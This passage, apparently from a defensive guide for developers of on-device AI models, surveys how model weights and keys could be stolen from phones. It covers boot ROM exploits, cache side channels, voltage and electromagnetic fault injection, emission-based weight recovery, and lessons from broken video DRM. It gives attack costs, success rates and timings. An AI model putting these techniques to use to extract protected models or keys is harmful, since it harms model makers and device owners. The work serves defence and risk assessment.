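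The affected products include the iPhone XS, XR and 11, several iPads and the HomePod mini, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. An attacker needs physical access to the device. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that the attack also requires a board with an RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller. The attacker gains control before iOS starts and can load a modified version of it. Paradigm Shift has published working code.

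Apple told SecurityWeek that the exploit gives no direct access to files, photos or messages (*New Exploit Bypasses Apple's Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*). Paradigm Shift said the Secure Enclave was unaffected but warned that the exploit opens more ways to attack it.

### What control of the main processor exposes

Apple's reassurance about users' data doesn't extend to Core ML models. Core ML decrypts the model into memory that iOS controls, so whoever controls iOS should be able to read the weights while the app uses them. This requires the modified system to still be able to obtain the model's key, and Apple could design its copy protection to prevent that. But if the app works normally on the altered phone, the system can still obtain the key.

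A developer who wraps the model key with a Secure Enclave key is in much the same position, because the unwrapped model key ends up in the app's ordinary memory. The Face ID networks are better protected, because on the A12 and A13 they run on the enclave's own neural processor, which usbliter8 doesn't directly reach.

Excluding these older chips would remove an easy target, but newer iPhones can also be compromised through flaws in iOS. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (November 2026) reported a jailbreak that survived an update to iOS 27.2. Apple can fix that kind of flaw, but an iPhone 11 will remain vulnerable to usbliter8 for as long as the phone works.

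A boot ROM flaw would do more damage on a phone that has TrustZone but no separate enclave. Ledger explains that on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 the boot ROM runs at EL3, the highest privilege level. Whoever controls it decides what loads next, including the secure operating system and the settings that keep Android out of secure memory. A flaw there could therefore expose even models that never leave the secure world, whereas on an iPhone it would expose only models decrypted by iOS.

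### Phones that can't be repaired

Some phones in any large fleet will never get a fix, either because the flaw is in the boot ROM or because the maker has stopped issuing updates. If a fleet has N phones, of which R have a known boot ROM flaw, E no longer receive updates and B are in both groups, the share beyond repair is:

(R + E − B) / N

If 400,000 out of ten million phones have a boot ROM flaw, 1.5 million are out of support and 300,000 are in both groups, then 1.6 million phones, or 16%, have at least one of the two problems.

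That number is a better measure of how many users the developer would exclude by refusing those phones than of the risk of serving them. An attacker needs only one such phone, so they can steal the model almost as easily from a fleet with 0.1% of them as from a fleet with 16%. A small share helps mainly because the developer can refuse those phones without excluding many users. If the share is too large for that, the developer could send those phones a less valuable model or run the feature on a server.

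For ordinary users, patch delay is the time between the chip maker's fix and its installation on the phone. An owner who wants to extract the model won't install the update, so for that attacker the delay lasts until the server stops releasing keys to unpatched phones.

A developer or reviewer can check the following for each supported phone:

- **Trusted applications.** Find out which ones share the secure world with the model, who wrote them and which of them ordinary apps can reach. Fuzz the model's own application, including wrong parameter types and shared memory that changes during a request. TÄMU is open source and can do this for several secure operating systems.
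- **Rollback counters.** Have the phone maker load an older, validly signed trusted application on a retail phone and confirm that the phone refuses it. Check that the maker raises the counter after security fixes, and that an old version of the model's application can't derive the current storage key.
- **Patch delay.** Compare the dates of past chip makers' fixes with the dates when the phone maker shipped them. Set a date after which the server refuses phones without a given fix, and treat any device secret that was exposed before the fix as lost.
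- **Phones beyond repair.** Match the chips in the fleet against known boot ROM flaws, add the models that no longer receive updates, and decide whether to refuse them before the model ships.

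## Checking for side channels and induced faults

Updates and rollback counters deal with software bugs, but correct software can still leak secrets through the chip it runs on. Although the memory controller stops Android from reading secure memory, it doesn't hide which parts of a cache the secure world uses, how long a job takes or how much power the chip draws. An attacker can also disturb the chip so that correct code gives a wrong result, such as accepting a bad signature.

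How much this costs the model's maker depends on what the attacker gets.

| What leaks | How much there is to recover | What it gives a thief |
|---|---|---|
| The model key | 256 bits | The whole model, since the encrypted file is easy to copy |
| The network's structure | Perhaps a few dozen numbers | Little, if the model follows a public design |
| The weights | 8 billion numbers for Llama-3-8B | The whole model |

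The key is much smaller than anything else worth stealing, and most successful attacks on phones have targeted keys or the checks that protect them.

### Shared caches and branch predictors

A processor core keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory much faster than DRAM. Android can't read the secure world's data there, but the two worlds compete for the same space. If an attacker fills part of the cache, lets a trusted application run, and then finds some of their own data gone, the application must have used memory that maps to that part of the cache. The attacker learns roughly which addresses the application used, but not what they contained. The branch predictor, which predicts where a program will jump next, can similarly reveal which instructions ran.

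Cache attacks can reveal which memory addresses a program reads. This is dangerous when the addresses depend on a secret, for instance when a few bits of a key decide which table entry the code reads. Two cache attacks from 2016, ARMageddon and TruSpy, targeted Arm chips. TruSpy recovered an encryption key from TrustZone, but only from deliberately weak code.

In *Hardware-Backed Heist*, Keegan Ryan (2019), a consultant at the security company NCC Group, recovered a 256-bit signing key from a real key store in Qualcomm's secure world on a Nexus 5X. He needed control of the kernel but no laboratory equipment. Kernel control also made his measurements much more precise than the earlier ones, because he could interrupt the trusted application many times during each signature and read the processor's count of cache misses.

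The attack relied on a weakness of elliptic-curve signatures. Each signature uses a fresh secret number k. For a message hash m, a private key x and a signature made up of r and s, with all arithmetic modulo a fixed number:

- signing: s = k⁻¹(m + rx)
- recovering the key: x = r⁻¹(sk − m)

Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key. Qualcomm's code behaved slightly differently depending on some of k's bits, which let Ryan recover part of k for some signatures. He collected 12,000 signatures in 14 hours, and 102 of them gave him four usable bits each. Each attempt to solve for the key combined 84 of these, or 336 bits of information about a 256-bit key. Two of the 102 were wrong, so he tried different selections, and the fifth worked.

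The flaw affected 35 Qualcomm chipsets. Ryan reported it in March 2018, and Qualcomm had distributed a fix by October. Phone makers and carriers took another six months to recertify their software. The Nexus 5X's latest firmware also cleared the branch predictor when switching worlds, but it didn't clear the caches nearest the core. On a Pixel XL, Ryan found the same signing method without the revealing branches.

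Ryan's result doesn't transfer directly to a device key that unwraps a model key, because unwrapping with RSA uses different arithmetic. But attestation keys are used for signing, so a similar flaw could let a thief forge a healthy phone's credentials. One defence Ryan suggests, limiting how often a key can be used, suits model keys well because an app unwraps its model key only once per start. If the secure hardware allowed 20 uses a day, an attacker would need 600 days to observe 12,000.

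### What a running language model gives away

A cache attack on the network itself would reveal much less, because a language model reads its weights in the same order whatever their values.

Wang and colleagues concede that TZ-LLM leaks the size of each part of the model and the length of each NPU job. These leaks also expose only the model's structure. For example, 32 similar groups in a row would suggest a network with 32 layers. Wang and colleagues suggest disguising the structure with dummy weights and calculations, but this would take up memory and time, so it makes sense only if the structure is itself a trade secret.

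### Faults from the phone's own power controls

Phones save energy by constantly adjusting the processor's voltage and clock speed. The kernel controls both, and its settings still apply when a core switches to the secure world.

A digital circuit works only if each signal arrives before the next tick of the clock:

T ≥ F + P + S + K

T is the time between clock ticks, F the delay inside the circuit element that sends the signal, P the longest travel time to the next element, S the time the signal must hold steady before the tick, and K a constant for the chip. At the Nexus 6's top advertised speed of 2.65 GHz, T is 0.38 billionths of a second. A faster clock shortens T, and a lower voltage lengthens P. If either change violates the inequality, the next element keeps its old value and the calculation goes wrong.

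In *CLKscrew*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) exploited this on a Nexus 6 with only a malicious kernel driver. They extracted an AES key from the secure world, although Ryan points out that the AES code was deliberately weak. They also disrupted a real signature check, in 65 attempts on average, so that the phone loaded a trusted application they had signed themselves. The second result is more worrying for a model's maker, because a thief could use such a fault to load an altered copy of the model's own application that gives the model key to Android.

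VoltJockey, which Qiu, Wang and colleagues published in 2019, achieved similar results on the same family of chips by lowering the voltage. The cores shared one voltage but had separate clocks, so a voltage that was safe for the attacker's slow core caused errors on the victim's fast one. Limiting clock speed alone would not be enough to prevent both attacks.

The chip and phone makers reproduced the CLKSCREW fault within three weeks and began working on mitigations, which Tang and colleagues don't describe. Fixed limits in the hardware are hard to add because makers learn a chip's safe range only by testing it after manufacture, the range varies from chip to chip, and the same power controller may serve several kinds of processor.

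Both attacks used phone chips from about 2014, so they are weak evidence about a phone sold in 2026. A reviewer should ask the chip maker whether the hardware rejects unsafe combinations of voltage and clock speed. The same question applies to NPUs, because Android keeps control of the NPU's power and clock in both TZ-LLM and ASGARD. A faulty NPU calculation would probably only corrupt an answer, but a phone maker should test this.

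### Faults from outside the chip

An owner who can open the device can induce faults without the kernel's power controls. NCC Group's *There's A Hole In Your SoC* (2020) describes an attack on a tablet with MediaTek's MT8163V chip. The researchers briefly lowered the voltage while the boot ROM was checking the next program's signature, which made the ROM accept an altered program. They needed access to the circuit board and less than $400 of equipment. They ran their own code before Android or the secure operating system started, and used it to read the boot ROM and the contents of fuses.

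Each attempt succeeded about 20% of the time, so 14 restarts gave a 95% chance of at least one success. Finding the right timing took several days, but an attacker has to do that only once for each kind of device. MediaTek told NCC Group that it planned to add protections against faults to a future chip, but NCC Group had no chance to test them.

Five years later, another MediaTek boot ROM failed in a similar way. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (3 December 2025) covers the Dimensity 7300, the chip later affected by the startup flaw CVE-2026-20435. Its boot ROM accepts simple repair commands over a cable but restricts which memory addresses they can reach. The researchers used electromagnetic pulses to bypass that restriction and run their own code at EL3. They had to open the phone and remove its main board, but Ledger has published the designs of the tools they used.

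Ledger could make about one attempt a second, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p, and:

probability of success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Average time | Time for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 50 minutes |

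Developing the attack took from February to early May 2025. Two engineers working on it full-time at $15,000 a month each would have cost about $90,000 in labour, far less than the millions of dollars it can take to develop a language model. Attacking each further phone would take less than an hour.

MediaTek replied that electromagnetic fault attacks are out of scope for this chip because it is meant for consumer products, not for finance or dedicated security modules. It said makers of products with higher security requirements, such as hardware crypto wallets, should add their own countermeasures. MediaTek also informed the affected phone makers, but they can't change a boot ROM. The reply is reasonable for an ordinary phone chip, but it means MediaTek doesn't promise a model's maker any protection against a phone owner who uses a pulse generator to induce faults.

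### Recovering weights from electromagnetic emissions

A thief who can't get the key might try to recover the weights while the network runs. The more bits flip when a number in a processor's register changes, the more the chip's electromagnetic emissions change. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this effect on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones.

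A neural network adds up its products one step at a time. For an input xⱼ, a weight wⱼ and a running total sⱼ:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

If the attacker knows the input and the previous total, the weight is the only unknown. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so the attacker can predict how many bits would flip for each one and see which prediction best fits the recorded emissions.

The attacker needs a probe directly above the graphics processor, an identical device to practise on, and knowledge of the network's structure and inputs. For the 8-bit weights, the attacker also has to choose the inputs. The target was a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters.

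| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Time to record emissions | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

At six minutes each, a million weights would take one computer about 11 years, though many computers could share the work. Horvath and colleagues said they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which doesn't help when the user is the one stealing the model. *BarraCUDA* targeted TensorRT, Nvidia's closed-source software for running neural networks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, concludes that even commercial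 platforms of this kind are vulnerable.

The follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), attacked tensor cores, the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in modern language models. On an Orin Nano, it recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network by modelling the emissions of 32 parallel calculations together, instead of treating all but one as noise. *Kraken* gives the average number of recordings per weight as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, and reports that *BarraCUDA* needed millions. This comparison overstates the improvement, because *BarraCUDA* averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board. But the new attack worked at a higher clock speed and on units that run more calculations at once.

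### Why a large language model is harder to extract

*Kraken* also includes a test on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a desktop graphics card. An antenna 100 cm away, behind glass, picked up emissions that depended on the weights. Using two million recordings, Horvath and colleagues tried to identify one weight from 5,106 candidates in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is good evidence that the weights leak, but it is very far from copying a model, and the researchers say the practical use is limited.

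The model's size is the most obvious obstacle to a full extraction. Even at *BarraCUDA*'s rate of five minutes per weight, one computer would take about 76,000 years to extract the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B.

The attacker also has less control over a language model's inputs. In the image network, the researchers set some inputs to zero so that a result depended on only one weight. A language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker who chooses the text can't choose those numbers freely. In the desktop test, each stored result combined eight 16-bit weights, so guessing them all together would mean trying 2¹²⁸ combinations. A shortcut reduces this to at most 2⁴⁴ per weight, but it requires holding part of the calculation constant, which might take a technique as advanced as laser fault injection.

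However, a thief may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA of rank 16 adds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. If each weight took five minutes, a hundred computers could recover the added weights in under five days. Nobody has shown that rate on a language model, but a company whose valuable work is all in the LoRA is much less protected by the number of weights a thief must recover.

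### Reading the memory chip

TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so the weights sit in DRAM as plaintext while the model runs. A thief who can read that memory directly can copy them instead of inferring them from side channels.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves TZ-LLM open to cold-boot attacks, in which an attacker cuts the power and reads the memory before its contents fade. Some bits may change before the attacker reads them. One wrong bit makes a key useless, but a network can probably tolerate a few, so an imperfect copy of the weights could still be valuable.

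An attacker could also record the signals between the processor and the memory chip. A processor running Llama-3-8B reads all the model's weights for every token, so the traffic for a single token would in principle contain the whole model. The recording equipment would have to capture many gigabytes a second, and many phones stack the memory on top of the processor, which makes the connections hard to reach. A camera with a separate memory chip on its circuit board is an easier target.

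The remedy is to encrypt memory in hardware, as Apple does for the Secure Enclave and Arm's realms do for virtual machines. A software update can't add this to a phone that lacks it. Keeping the weights in the processor chip's own secure memory would also work, but only for a very small network.

### Which defences are worth their cost

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how often a key can be used | Cache attacks on keys | Almost nothing |
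| Remove branches and table lookups that depend on secrets | Cache attacks on keys | Expert work and a software update |
| Clear caches and branch predictors between worlds | Cache attacks | Slower switching |
| Keep the device key in a secure element | Stealing that key through the main chip | An extra chip, which many phones lack |
| Repeat critical checks and add random delays | Faults | Little time, but a new chip if the code is in the boot ROM |
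| Detect sudden voltage drops | Voltage faults | Extra circuits in a new chip |
| Shuffle or mask the network's arithmetic | Recovering weights from emissions | Slower answers |
| Encrypt memory | Cold-boot attacks and probes | A new chip |

The first two are worth doing for any model because they add little overhead and protect the secret that is easiest to steal. Clearing the caches is harder to justify for a design like TZ-LLM because it switches worlds for every NPU job. A secure element protects only the device key, by keeping it away from the main processor's caches and faults.

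NCC Group considers fast voltage detectors the most effective defence against voltage faults, and says that repeated checks and random delays only make an attack harder. The attacks on the ESP32 V3 and the RP2350 got past repeated checks and glitch detectors, which suggests caution about both defences. A chip maker that claims protection against faults should therefore say which kinds of fault it tested.

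Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications, and masking mixes random numbers into them, so that the emissions no longer match an attacker's predictions. A developer can add either one without new hardware, but both slow the model's answers. That slowdown is hard to justify for a large language model, because extracting its weights from emissions is the least practical of these attacks. Shuffling makes more sense for a small, valuable network in a camera, or for a LoRA. Metal shielding would block a distant antenna, but the device's owner can remove it.

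The easiest check is to ask the chip maker which physical attacks are in scope. MediaTek has answered that question for the Dimensity 7300, and a developer who needs more protection can leave phones with that chip off the supported list.

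## Preparing for leaked keys: what video copy protection shows

Someone may break a chip after a developer has put it on the supported list and shipped the model to millions of phones. Film companies have dealt with this problem for years, because streaming services send films to people who might like to keep and share a copy, and rely on those people's own devices to prevent it. This is the longest-running test of using people's own hardware to hide content from them. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) cites an estimate that Google's system, Widevine, is on more than five billion devices. Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay, which also protects Core ML models, do the same job.

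### From a factory key to a picture

Patat and colleagues worked out Widevine's design by analysing its software on four Android phones. The root of trust is a 128-byte record called a keybox, which the factory installs. It contains a 32-byte device identifier, a 16-byte AES key called the device key, a 72-byte token and eight bytes for checking that the record is intact. The device key doesn't decrypt films directly. Several other keys come in between:

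1. **Provisioning.** The device asks a Google server for an RSA-2048 private key, usually only once. Widevine uses keys derived from the device key to authenticate the request and decrypt the reply. It then re-encrypts the RSA key for storage on that device.
2. **Licence request.** When the user picks a film, Widevine signs a request with the RSA key. The streaming service's licence server replies with a session key that only this RSA key can decrypt.
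3. **Content keys.** Widevine derives three more keys from the session key. It uses them to check the server's messages and decrypt the film's content keys. Each content key comes with a time limit and a list of permitted uses.
4. **Playback.** Widevine decrypts the film with a content key.

The security level determines where these steps happen. At L3, the lowest level, they run in ordinary software, which hides its keys through obfuscation (deliberately confusing code). At L1, a trusted application handles the keys and decrypts the film, and the decoded frames stay in protected memory. Android passes in the encrypted data but can't read those frames. If the video leaves the device through an HDMI cable, another encryption system, HDCP, can protect it on the way to the screen.

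Streaming services allow HD and 4K at Widevine L1. According to Fora Soft's *Widevine L1 vs L2 vs L3*, they cap L3 at a resolution between 480p and 1080p, depending on the service. Almost no device uses L2, which decrypts video inside the TEE but decodes it outside.

### The record since 2019

Researchers have broken L3 repeatedly. Patat and colleagues recount that David Buchanan announced a break of the Linux version in 2019, and that Tomer Hadad published a browser extension containing a private key from the Windows version in 2020. Google had GitHub remove the extension and its copies. Patat and colleagues then recovered the L3 keybox from a Nexus 5. They controlled the phone but didn't need to defeat the obfuscation, because the obfuscated code left the keybox in memory it had finished using. Google issued a patch and paid a reward. In October 2025, *Revisiting Widevine L3*, a talk at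 the security conference hack.lu, demonstrated another break of an old version's root of trust.

The Nexus 5 was an old phone, but many streaming apps still ran on it. Services give every L3 device the same content keys for a film, so an attacker can break whichever device is easiest.

L1 has failed too, though less often in public. In *Wideshears* (Black Hat Asia, 2021), Zhao attacked Widevine inside Qualcomm's secure world and recovered a Pixel 4's keybox, but didn't show how to decrypt a film with it. Patat and colleagues later published the missing steps, without any root keys. The researchers who took over a Redmi phone's secure world also obtained its device key for protected video.

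The public record probably understates the problem. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Takes Down Widevine Dump Forks Following MPA Complaint* (2022) reports that scripts on GitHub could download HD video from Netflix, Amazon and Disney+, and that most of these tools had already circulated elsewhere, often in private groups.

PlayReady has two comparable levels, SL2000 for software and SL3000 for hardware. *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* describes how Security Explorations, a small research company, broke the software level on Windows in 2024 after about nine months of work. The company recovered content keys from five services, including Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and decrypted 1080p films from Canal+. It also extracted the private keys that identify a Windows computer to licence servers, so other software could pose as that computer. Some computers had hardware protection, but their owners could switch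 it off, and none of the services tested required it.

The company wanted to sell its findings, so it had a reason to exaggerate them. But there is evidence that the recovered keys were genuine. Each licence carries an authentication code made with a key that is delivered alongside the content key, and the recovered keys reproduced that code. The services neither confirmed nor denied the break, although Amazon said it had no evidence of misuse. Microsoft asked for the details and received the full research in November 2024. Eleven months later, the final regular update of Windows 10 still contained the weakness behind the first attack.

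Certificates for the hardware level, SL3000, also leaked in 2025. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reports that someone published them on GitHub, which could let pirates decrypt 4K films. Microsoft had GitHub remove them, and Amazon suspended accounts that used them. Nobody has publicly explained where the certificates came from.

A more recent attack bypassed the keys. Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026), in *Now Playing in Plaintext*, ran a hypervisor underneath Windows and copied the decrypted sound on its way to the audio hardware. This worked on Netflix with both Widevine L1 and PlayReady SL3000. The video stayed safe because it is protected all the way to the screen, while the protection for audio ends earlier. The researchers reported the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the vendors' response in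 June 2026.

### How services recover

A service's first response to a compromised device is to stop giving it keys. According to Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, Widevine has revoked individual devices daily and whole device series monthly since 2023. The monthly revocation falls on the fourth Tuesday, so a series that just misses it could keep access for up to five weeks.

Revocation works only if a thief can't easily get another identity. Microsoft took two years to revoke the certificate of a Canal+ set-top box that Security Explorations had compromised. The researchers got their tool working again in less than an hour by substituting an identity from a Windows computer, which the server accepted as a set-top box. Security Explorations later reported in *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025) that Microsoft's server also issues certificates to made-up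 computers, apparently without limit.

Widevine can also downgrade a device series instead of revoking it, so owners can still watch films, but not in the best quality. This makes it easier to act against a popular phone, since most of its owners have done nothing wrong.

Renewing the software helps when the flaw is in code the vendor can replace. Google released new Widevine software with Chrome 142 on 28 October 2025. Axinom reports that Google scheduled every earlier version to be deactivated twelve weeks later, on 20 January 2026. Browsers update themselves, so this is much faster than waiting for phone makers to distribute firmware.

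In March 2025 Widevine also announced that it would stop supporting offline licences in desktop browsers. Separately, *Narrowbeer* (Roudot and Sabt, 2025) describes a way to reuse licences in these browsers indefinitely, even without a subscription.

Changing the content keys is a separate measure from limiting how long a licence lasts. Security Explorations found that licences for live channels on Canal+ lasted eight hours, but the channels were still using the same content keys 17 days later. A player that follows the rules stops when the licence expires, but a pirate who has the key can go on using it until the service encrypts its video with a new one.

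Services may also hide a unique mark, called a watermark, in each customer's copy so they can trace a leaked film to an account. This doesn't help if pirates share only the key, because they never release a marked copy. Several customers can also combine their copies to obscure the mark.

All these measures depend on servers that can fail. DoveRunner's *Widevine Provisioning Service Outage Causing WebOS and Android Error 6002* reports that Google's provisioning service was down for about 25 hours in November 2025, and some smart TVs and Android devices couldn't play protected video.

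### How a model differs from a film

Films and games earn much of their money soon after release. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DRM* describes a study which found that copy protection for video games matters mainly in the first three months. Protection can therefore succeed even if it lasts only a few months. A model also loses value when better ones appear, but until then a stolen copy works as well as the original, and whoever has it can retrain it for other purposes.

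A leak also exposes a smaller share of what a streaming service owns than of what a model maker owns, since the model maker may have only one model worth stealing. A leaked content key decrypts one film, and the rest of the catalogue stays encrypted. A leaked device key decrypts everything that device may play, but not films released after the service revokes the key.

Films are also easier to process securely than language models. A video decoder needs only a few frames in memory at a time, even though a two-hour film at five megabits per second is about 4.5 GB, more than half the size of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B. The decoder is also fixed hardware that does the same job for every film. A language model needs all its weights available and a large program to run it on general-purpose processors.

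A model is easier to protect than a film in one way, because its weights never have to leave the protected memory. A film has to reach the viewer's eyes and ears, so someone can always record it there, as Ruytenberg and colleagues did with the sound. A model's user sees only its answers, although a thief can still use those to train an imitation.

A developer can do something fairly close to lowering picture quality by sending the full model to phones with strong protection and a smaller one to the rest. The smaller model should have been trained separately, or at least be much less capable. Storing the full model's weights with fewer bits isn't enough, because a 4-bit copy often performs nearly as well as the 8-bit one.

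### Preparing before anything leaks

Most of these measures work for a model only if the developer builds them in before release. First, the developer needs a new model key for each version, which the server wraps separately for each phone. Downloads should also require a login. Security Explorations found that some services let anyone download their encrypted films, which makes unusual downloads hard to notice. Every valuable part of the model needs encryption, including small add-ons such as LoRAs. Netflix encrypted its video but not its audio, and didn't realise this until Patat and colleagues pointed it out.

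The server should also record each phone's chip, firmware version and security level when it releases a key. The operator can then cut off one group of phones within minutes of learning about a flaw, instead of waiting for a monthly list or for Google to revoke the phones' attestation keys. Grouping is most useful when each group gets different model weights, since separate keys add little if the weights are the same.

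Marking each phone's copy sounds expensive, since ten million phones would need ten million different 2 GB files. But the developer could split the model into 24 parts and make two slightly different versions of each:

2²⁴ = 16,777,216 combinations

Every phone can have its own combination of part versions, while the servers store only 4 GB. Each version of each part has its own key, and a phone gets the 24 keys for its combination, which total 768 bytes.

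Two thieves who compared their copies would find that about 12 parts differ, and could mix those parts to disguise the source. The 12 or so parts their copies share would match about 2,400 of the ten million phones. With 48 parts instead of 24, their copies would share about 24, and on average fewer than one other phone would match. A larger group of thieves could still defeat the scheme.

AttestLLM's watermarks suggest that a model can carry hidden marks with little loss of accuracy, but AttestLLM uses them to recognise an approved model, not to tell millions of copies apart. A developer would need to test that every combination of parts works well and that the marks survive retraining and rounding to fewer bits.

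A mark also identifies a phone, which may not lead to the thief. The thief may have bought the phone second-hand for cash, or obtained the AI model with a leaked attestation key from somebody else's phone. Even so, knowing the type of phone and its firmware could help the developer find the flaw.

### When to stop shipping to a broken chip

Suppose researchers publish an attack on a chip that many of a developer's customers have. Let R be the profit from sending those customers the next version, V the loss if that version leaks, and p the extra chance that it leaks because those phones receive it. The developer should leave them out if:

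p × V > R

If 500,000 phones have the chip and each would bring in $2, R is $1 million. If a leak would cost $20 million, the developer should stop once p is above 5%. A working public attack that takes an hour per phone would probably raise p above 5% for any model that people want to steal.

If another supported chip is just as easy to break, p is close to zero for either chip alone. The developer then has to either drop both chips or keep both and accept the risk.

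Customers with a broken chip could still get the smaller model or use the feature through a server. They can also keep the version they already have, since deleting it would annoy honest users and a thief could have copied it by then.

### After the weights are public

What a developer can still protect depends on what has leaked. If only an attestation key has leaked, the server can refuse that key before anyone uses it to request the model. A leaked model key is almost as bad as leaked weights, because thousands of people may have kept the encrypted file and could decrypt it. Once the plaintext weights are public, none of these measures can make that version of the model secret again.

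| Step | What it can still save |
|---|---|
| Use a new model key | The next version, if it differs enough from the leaked one |
| Revoke the phone that leaked | Later versions, until the thief gets another phone |
| Refuse a broken chip or old firmware | Later versions, if no other supported phone is as easy to break |
| Fix the software | Later versions, on phones that can prove they have the fix |
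| Send weaker phones a smaller model | The full model, if only the smaller one leaked |
| Read the marks in the leaked copy | Nothing directly, but they may reveal the source and support a legal claim |
| Send takedown notices | Some sales, by making the copy harder to find |

Takedown notices are worth sending because they cost little and a company that wants to avoid lawsuits may not use a stolen model. But Widevine tools kept appearing on GitHub despite takedowns. GitHub removed some in 2020 and 2022, and TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* describes another removal after a complaint from OnlyFans.

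The developer can also consider removing the protection from the leaked version. If isolation makes the first answer slower or takes memory from other apps, honest users have to put up with that even though the weights are no longer secret. But isolation that also keeps users' conversations private is worth keeping even after the weights leak.
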